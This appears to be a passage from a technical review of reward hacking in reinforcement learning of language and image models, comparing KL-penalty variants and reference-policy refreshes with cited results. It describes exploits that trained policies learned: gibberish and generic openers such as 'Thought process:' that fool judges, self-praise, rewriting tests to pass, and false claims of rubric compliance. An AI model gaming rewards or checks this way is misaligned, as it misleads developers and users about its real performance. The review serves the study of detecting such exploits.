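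The other configurations followed the same pattern. Ordinary training raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 but lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction less, to 34.64, but also raised quality slightly, to 4.59. On three other benchmarks with more detailed criteria, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those given ordinary training did so in 14.

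The researchers also tried giving the bonus to responses that a model judge rated highly, instead of using likelihood. For Tülu 3 8B, CALIF used no judge but came fairly close to the quality achieved with a 30-billion-parameter judge (5.23 against 5.43), and its constraint satisfaction was higher (29.78 against 26.89). The quality comparison favours the judge because the researchers gave it the same instructions they used for the final evaluation.

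#### From averages to individual responses

All these likelihoods are averages over many responses, so they don't give a hit rate or false-positive rate. The fall from −1.50 to −5.91 is large, but a few extremely unlikely answers could account for much of it. Averaging per token can also make even a correct answer look unlikely if it is short.

One set of published examples fits the marker well, with less likely answers scoring lower for quality. The request was to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The original model's answer had a log-likelihood of −1.25 nats per token and a quality score of 5 out of 10. Ordinary training produced an answer with a log-likelihood of −5.05 and a quality score of 2, while CALIF produced one with −0.84 and 7. But researchers picked these three answers as illustrations, so they can't establish either rate.

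CALIF's lower bound would be a natural threshold for measuring both rates among responses that meet their constraints. People should rate the answers, because language models produced all the quality scores in these experiments and policies can learn to mislead such judges.

### Penalising only doubtful samples

CALIF keeps the reference policy as a standard for every response. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that most samples in image generation don't need such a standard. They work with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Reward hacking is a familiar problem in image generation too. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes runs in which the reward keeps rising while images develop artefacts and oversaturated colours.

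He and colleagues start from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, in which two images with equal proxy rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. If two images are equally good but the reference policy rarely produces one of them, the penalty keeps that one rare. If the proxy ranks two images correctly, following it does no harm, and a penalty only slows learning. They conclude that only samples with misleading proxy rewards need a penalty.

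A training program can't know which rewards are misleading, so GARDO looks for disagreement between reward models. For each image it computes

uncertainty = (share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy) − (average share that it beats on two other reward models)

GARDO uses two extra models, one for aesthetics and one for general human preference, only to select which samples to penalize, and doesn't optimize for their scores. An image that scores higher than 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on these two models has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the 10% of samples with the highest uncertainty, and adjusts this share slightly during training.

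GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy when the measured KL loss exceeds 0.0001 or after 100 training steps, whichever comes first. It gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt.

#### A good region that the reference policy avoids

A universal KL penalty can suppress high-reward outputs, as He et al. showed in a toy experiment. They trained a very small diffusion model on points in several clusters, then rewarded it for producing points in certain places. One high-reward cluster, in the centre, had only a tenth of the reference density of the others. The model barely improved with a strong KL penalty and collapsed onto a few clusters with a weak one. GARDO reached the maximum reward and found every high-reward cluster, including the central one.

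A low-likelihood marker would rank points in the central cluster as the most suspicious of the high-reward points, although nothing is wrong with their reward. The example is mild, since a factor of ten is only 2.3 nats. The discovery also wasn't due entirely to the gate, because the researchers found the central cluster even when they used only the extra weight on diversity.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a KL weight of 0.04 on every sample raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. For eleven objects, the success rates were 1%, 7%, 15% and 18%, in the same order. Pictures with the right number of objects were rare under the reference policy, and penalizing every sample limited an ability the user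 wanted.

#### Results on image quality

One of the main experiments used GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image has the right objects, colours and positions, as the proxy. The table also gives HPSv3, a learned measure of human preference not used in training, and a measure of how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
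| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every sample | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the proxy score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. The ordinary penalty gave better-looking images by that measure, but a lower proxy score after the same 2,000 steps. On a second task, drawing legible text, GARDO came closer to achieving both a high proxy score and good image quality. Its text accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.93 without a penalty and 0.86 with the ordinary one, and its HPSv3 score of 9.75 was about the same as the original model's.

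With a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, GARDO did better than the ordinary penalty on both measures. After 400 steps, it scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, compared with 0.72 and 11.51.

These numbers come from automatic measures, not human raters. He and colleagues also report results on aesthetics and ImageReward, but the same two models select samples for the penalty, so they are not fully independent tests. The experiments always combine the gate with a refreshed reference policy, so they can't show how much each contributes.

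GARDO detects exploits by checking whether other reward models agree about a sample, rather than whether the reference policy would have produced it. This avoids flagging an image merely for being new, but it requires suitable extra reward models and misses any exploit that all of them score highly.

### Refreshing the reference policy

Researchers refreshed the reference policy in language-model training before GARDO. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) used the method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours. As the policy moved away from a fixed reference, the KL term came to dominate the loss and learning slowed. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the team replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the current one and restarted the optimiser. Progress then resumed, including on coding problems where scores had dropped sharply. The team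 often changed the data or other settings at the same time, so the refresh may not account for all of the improvement.

In the ideal case, refreshing the reference policy is equivalent to weakening the penalty. The first stage of training multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. If the result becomes the new reference policy, the second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again, for a total of exp(2r/β). Ackermann and colleagues show that the best policy after i stages is the one that a single stage with a penalty of β/i would give. Five stages at β = 0.1 therefore let the policy move as far from the original as one stage at β = 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible log-ratio from the original policy rises from 10 nats after one stage at β = 0.1 to 50 after five.

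#### What a refresh gains

Real training doesn't reach the ideal, and the path it takes can affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one.

| Reference policy | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
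|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Refreshed | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

When tested on Pythia 1B, weakening the penalty against a fixed reference policy didn't produce the same gains as refreshing the reference. The researchers suggest that training for long enough between refreshes settles the policy in regions where small changes make little difference to the reward, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there. The reward model's errors on the policy's own responses fell during each stage. But on AlpacaFarm instructions, refreshing the reference beat keeping it fixed for only one of three model sizes. The largest model won 49.2% of comparisons with refreshing and 52.8% with a fixed reference. The researchers also warn that the reward model can be wrong in a region where the reward changes little, in which case this mechanism gives no protection.

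Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a fixed reference policy can fail for another reason. They measure coverage by the expected number of attempts a policy needs to produce an optimal response. In their example, the original policy needs at most six attempts. A standard training algorithm then raises the average reward while making the optimal response exponentially less likely, and needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it must be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the optimal response has become unlikely. Refreshing the reference policy permits a strong penalty at every stage while still letting the policy reach the optimum through a series of small moves.

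In such a run, the best response has a large negative log-ratio for much of training, while mediocre responses have positive ones. The log-ratio would be misleading even without reward hacking. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, refreshing the reference policy makes training find it more reliably.

#### What a refresh risks

Refreshing the reference policy makes the policy's current habits count as normal behaviour. Suppose developers refresh the reference policy after the model has learned to praise the user's taste in kettles. The new reference policy gives each token of the praise a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.01. The summed log-likelihood of the praise rises from −46.1 to −6.9, and its log-ratio falls from 39.1 to zero. The KL penalty no longer discourages the praise, and a marker that uses the new reference policy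 no longer flags it as unusual.

The usual triggers for a refresh make this more likely. GARDO refreshes when the KL loss is high, and NVIDIA did so after KL spikes or falling validation scores. A policy that has begun to exploit its reward may show the same signs. At one stage, NVIDIA's model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team changed the reward to penalise responses that didn't end properly.

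Wolf and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of the danger. They put a language model with 410 million parameters through four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses and training a new reward model. Some runs restarted each round from the original supervised model, while others continued from the latest policy and measured KL divergence from there. Restarting from the original was the most reliable. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimised early and did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This happened even though each new reward model was trained on examples of the policy's recent behaviour, an advantage that a refresh alone doesn't provide. Starting each round from a blend of old and new weights worked better on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most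 still did not recover.

*ARMOR* (2026) uses an earlier version of the policy as an anchor during training, and found that replacing the anchor every 80 to 160 steps gave better results than keeping it fixed. Starting from a checkpoint whose performance had already dropped still brought an improvement, but the final result was markedly worse than from a good checkpoint. A sample of responses is therefore worth checking against gold labels before each replacement.

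Developers can also refresh the reference policy for training and keep the original for detection. Log-ratios add up across refreshes, so a response's log-ratio against the original policy equals its log-ratio against the latest reference plus whatever it gained before the last refresh. If the praise has a log-ratio of 39 against the original policy and zero against the latest reference, the model learned to produce it before the last refresh. Scoring the same response under the saved checkpoints would show roughly when.

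## Exploits that the reference model finds likely

A reward model can also overrate features of ordinary text, such as a friendly tone or a confident claim. If the reference policy already writes this way, a marker based on low likelihood will miss the exploit.

Perplexity, which is higher for less likely text, gives a rough scale for sorting exploits. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that make a language-model judge accept wrong answers. They considered only continuations to which the model itself assigned high probability, and the strings they found had perplexities between 1 and 100. Gradient-based attacks produce strings with perplexities between a million and a hundred million. The table adds averages for Qwen3-1.7B from the CALIF experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

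| Text | Perplexity | Log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|
| Strings from gradient-based attacks | 1 million to 100 million | −13.8 to −18.4 |
| Answers after training on a checking program alone | 369 | −5.91 |
| Ordinary strings that fool model judges | 1 to 100 | 0 to −4.6 |
| The original model's own answers | 4.5 | −1.50 |
| Repetitive answers after training that rewarded likelihood | 2.0 | −0.68 |

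These figures come from different models and prompts, so only large gaps between them are informative. Even so, the strings that fool judges overlap in likelihood with normal text.

### Gibberish

The marker should work best on gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce gibberish that reward models score highly. The attacking model writes a response, a fixed table swaps each token for another, and the reward model scores the scrambled text. The attacking model is then trained to raise that score by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The table was either a random shuffle of the vocabulary or a mapping from each token to the one with the same number in a different model's vocabulary.

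The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The researchers compared eight responses to each of 100 prompts with answers from GPT-5:

| Text | Mean reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
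| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response repeated programming terms such as "Concat", mixed with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

The paper gives no perplexities, but an ordinary language model would almost never write such text, so reference likelihood should easily separate it from any good answer. The per-token average may be the weakest version of the score here, because the gibberish repeats itself. The repetition also seems to affect the reward. In the version with another model's vocabulary, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30.

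The low score for random tokens shows that most nonsense doesn't earn a high reward. Shuffled text averaged −18.15 before training, so the attack had to search for the rare patterns that scored well. Ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle to find these patterns because the policy would almost never produce them. The marker therefore works best on an exploit that normal training is unlikely to produce.

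### Generic openers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a more ordinary exploit, discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked whether each response matched a reference answer. The policy stopped solving the problems and wrote only phrases such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

The researchers then gave ten blank or generic responses to various judges. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. Further training can fix the problem for known patterns. When the researchers added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to a judge's training data, the judge accepted almost none of the ten responses.

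A response often begins with a phrase like this but rarely ends there. Suppose the reference policy begins 5% of its solutions with a certain opener and stops right after it in one of every million of those solutions. The complete response then has a log-likelihood of −3.0 − 13.8 = −16.8 nats. This is far higher than the −102.2 of the ordinary explanation of how to descale a kettle, so a marker based on the sum would miss it. If the opener and the end token total four tokens, the average is −4.2 nats per token, which looks suspicious. If they total ten, the average is −1.7, which is close to normal.

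The log-ratio does better. If training makes the policy give this response every time, the response's log-ratio is 16.8 nats regardless of its length. In the collapsed run, the KL divergence did surge as responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, though a simple length check would also have caught the problem.

Li, Wu and Liu saw a more extreme version when they trained a small model on maths problems with an unprotected judge. In five of the ten runs on one dataset, the policy learned to collect many undeserved rewards. Across two datasets, 88% of the wrong responses that the judge accepted were empty. The reference likelihood of an empty response is the probability of ending the text immediately, which is presumably tiny for a model that normally answers questions.

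The exploit is harder to detect when the policy also writes a solution, because a few ordinary tokens at the end of a long solution would hardly change its likelihood under the reference model. Li, Wu and Liu added their strings to the end of wrong solutions. One judge accepted 58.1% of these solutions on average, though most others accepted fewer than a quarter.

### Pleasantries and self-praise

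A fluent, complete answer can also contain flattery and confident padding. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases of this sort in a reward to see when a policy would learn to exploit them. One model judge scored each response on its task, and another added 0.5 points if the response contained a chosen pattern. They trained Qwen3-4B on this reward and also asked it directly to produce each pattern. The table shows how often it succeeded when asked, and the training step at which it began exploiting the bonus.

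| Pattern | Success when asked | Start of hacking, instruction following | Start of hacking, health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 100% | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Good wishes | 98.7% | None | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | 95% | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Fixed format | 66% | Step 301 | None |

A model that can write something on request may still be unlikely to write it unprompted. Qwen3-4B praised itself 95% of the time when asked, but took more than 450 training steps to start doing so for the bonus. The policy learned to exploit good wishes fastest in health advice, where they come naturally. It never learned to exploit them in the instruction-following task, which the researchers attribute to how rare such phrases are there.

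Exploits that are likely under the reference policy are a problem for the marker, because the patterns training finds first are probably ones the reference policy already uses. Suppose the reference policy ends one health answer in ten with good wishes, and the trained policy does so every time. If nothing else changes, the log-ratio of trained to reference likelihood for such an answer is only 2.3 nats.

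How common a pattern is doesn't fully explain when hacking starts. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so training on the task itself would tend to discourage it. The patterns that took hold early were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. This comparison covers only six runs, so it is suggestive at best.

Scoring a padded and a concrete version of the same answer under the reference policy would show whether it assigns the padded one a higher likelihood. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studies biases in preference models, includes prompts for producing such pairs. The prompts have a model rewrite an answer to sound comprehensive while giving little detail, and then make it concrete again at about the same length.

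### Exploits learned in fine-tuning

The reference policy can also learn an exploit during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles presented as programming tasks. The model receives a puzzle file and a test file, and it can cheat by editing either.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions for the fine-tuning data and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct one. The researchers kept the solutions that passed the tests, a common filter that also lets successful cheats through. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 solutions were cheats.

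Models fine-tuned on this data hardly cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but many learned to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on over 96% of problems, although it had not learned to cheat when trained without the fine-tuning. It nearly always cheated by rewriting the tests, which was one of o4-mini's methods. A smaller model that discovered how to cheat without fine-tuning changed the puzzle's target number instead. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the same data.

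If a fine-tuned model cheats 1.2% of the time and training raises this to 96%, cheating becomes 80 times as likely. This increase adds only 4.4 nats to a response's log-ratio, less than the 4.9 nats added by a correct solution that the model used to find once in 128 attempts and now finds almost every time.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious exploit in answers to science questions. A model judge graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. To prepare a smaller model for reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on responses from a larger teacher model. They showed the teacher the rubric and told it to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric.

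After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the smaller model's responses for mentioning the rubric or including claims about their own quality. One response to a request for a physics derivation claimed to contain the full derivation and to be at least 7,000 words long. It got full marks, while another model's response that contained actual formulas got 0.648. When the researchers had the judge regrade the flagged responses without giving credit for such claims, the average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

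Starting reinforcement learning from a model trained with on-policy distillation instead mostly avoided the problem. In this kind of distillation, the smaller model writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889.

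The researchers suggest that the teacher's responses mixed claims of compliance with real content, and that the smaller model learned to imitate both. Reinforcement learning could then have favoured the claims because the judge accepted them. In a separate run, they removed the instruction to maximise the score, and the fine-tuned model developed another exploit, writing outlines that told the reader what to discuss instead of discussing it. After 896 steps, regrading cut the average score in that run from 0.677 to 0.362. The instruction alone therefore can't explain the problem.

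A check for low likelihood under the fine-tuned model may miss habits that the model learned from its teacher. Also scoring responses under the model from before fine-tuning would show which ones fine-tuning made more likely. But it would also flag useful things that the model learned from the teacher.

### The probability of a behaviour

Suppose the reference policy cheats on a coding problem once in 100 tries. Cheating is then fairly common, but any particular cheating program can still have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, just as an honest program can. If K is the set of all cheating responses and y is one of them, then

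log π_ref(y|x) = log π_ref(K|x) + log π_ref(y|x, K)

The first term on the right is the log-probability of cheating at all, which is −4.6 nats. The second is the log-probability of writing this exact program, given that the model is cheating. It might be −100 nats for a program of a few hundred tokens, and it varies a lot with length and wording. The marker uses the sum, so this variation can easily hide the 4.6 nats.

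Looking for the least likely token may not help, because if a single token determines whether the model cheats, the cheating token has a probability of about 0.01, the same as each number in the earlier example of ten random two-digit numbers.

But reinforcement learning can easily find behaviour this common. If the policy produces 256 responses per training step, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them cheats. If training makes the policy cheat every time without changing how it cheats, each cheating response has a log-ratio of 4.6 nats, the same as a correct solution that was once equally rare.

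In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) estimated how likely Qwen3 models were to cheat before any reinforcement learning. They gave the models about 1,000 coding problems with a deliberate loophole. The instructions mentioned a test function without showing it, so a model could write its own easy test and pass. They drew 1,024 responses per problem and counted how many cheated. For a second loophole, which let models hard-code the answers to visible examples, they drew 256.

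Counting avoids the problem of wording because every way of cheating adds to the same total. It also gives fairly tight limits. If none of 1,024 responses to a problem cheats, the model's rate of cheating on that problem is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the researchers needed a program to recognise cheating, and such a program can flag cheating responses without using likelihood. Counting therefore helps developers predict exploits they already know about, while the marker is meant to find unknown ones.

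The initial rate predicted later hacking poorly. Deng and colleagues recorded the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its responses. A model that cheated more often at first could take longer to reach this point, and the same model could reach it at very different times depending on the training settings. Sampling more responses per problem sped up hacking, as did starting with easy problems. With the hard-coding loophole, incorrect programs that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at first, but obvious hard-coding came to dominate even though it was initially much rarer.

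Predictions improved when the researchers also modelled the training process. Their simulator starts from the measured rates, then repeatedly samples responses and updates the rates. They fitted the update rule, including how a reward on one problem affects behaviour on others, to ten real training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used the simulator to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups. The average error in the median time was 11.3%, and the predicted times had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones. Predictions from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs with identical settings varied so much.

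Effects that spread between prompts help explain why the initial rate isn't enough. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied these effects in a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The task was 64 multiplication problems, and a faulty checker accepted one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers. Under ideal KL-penalised optimisation, this share would not change.

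In real training, the share depended on how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem. When one wrong answer earned a reward on all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, although the runs varied widely. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Because the problems share weights, rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

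Generic openers are a natural example of an exploit that spreads this way, since a judge that accepts one often accepts it on many prompts. In the experiment, Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors, and found that the model's true accuracy after training could differ by up to 38 percentage points depending on the repair. They recommend starting repairs with the mistakes that the model already makes on many prompts.
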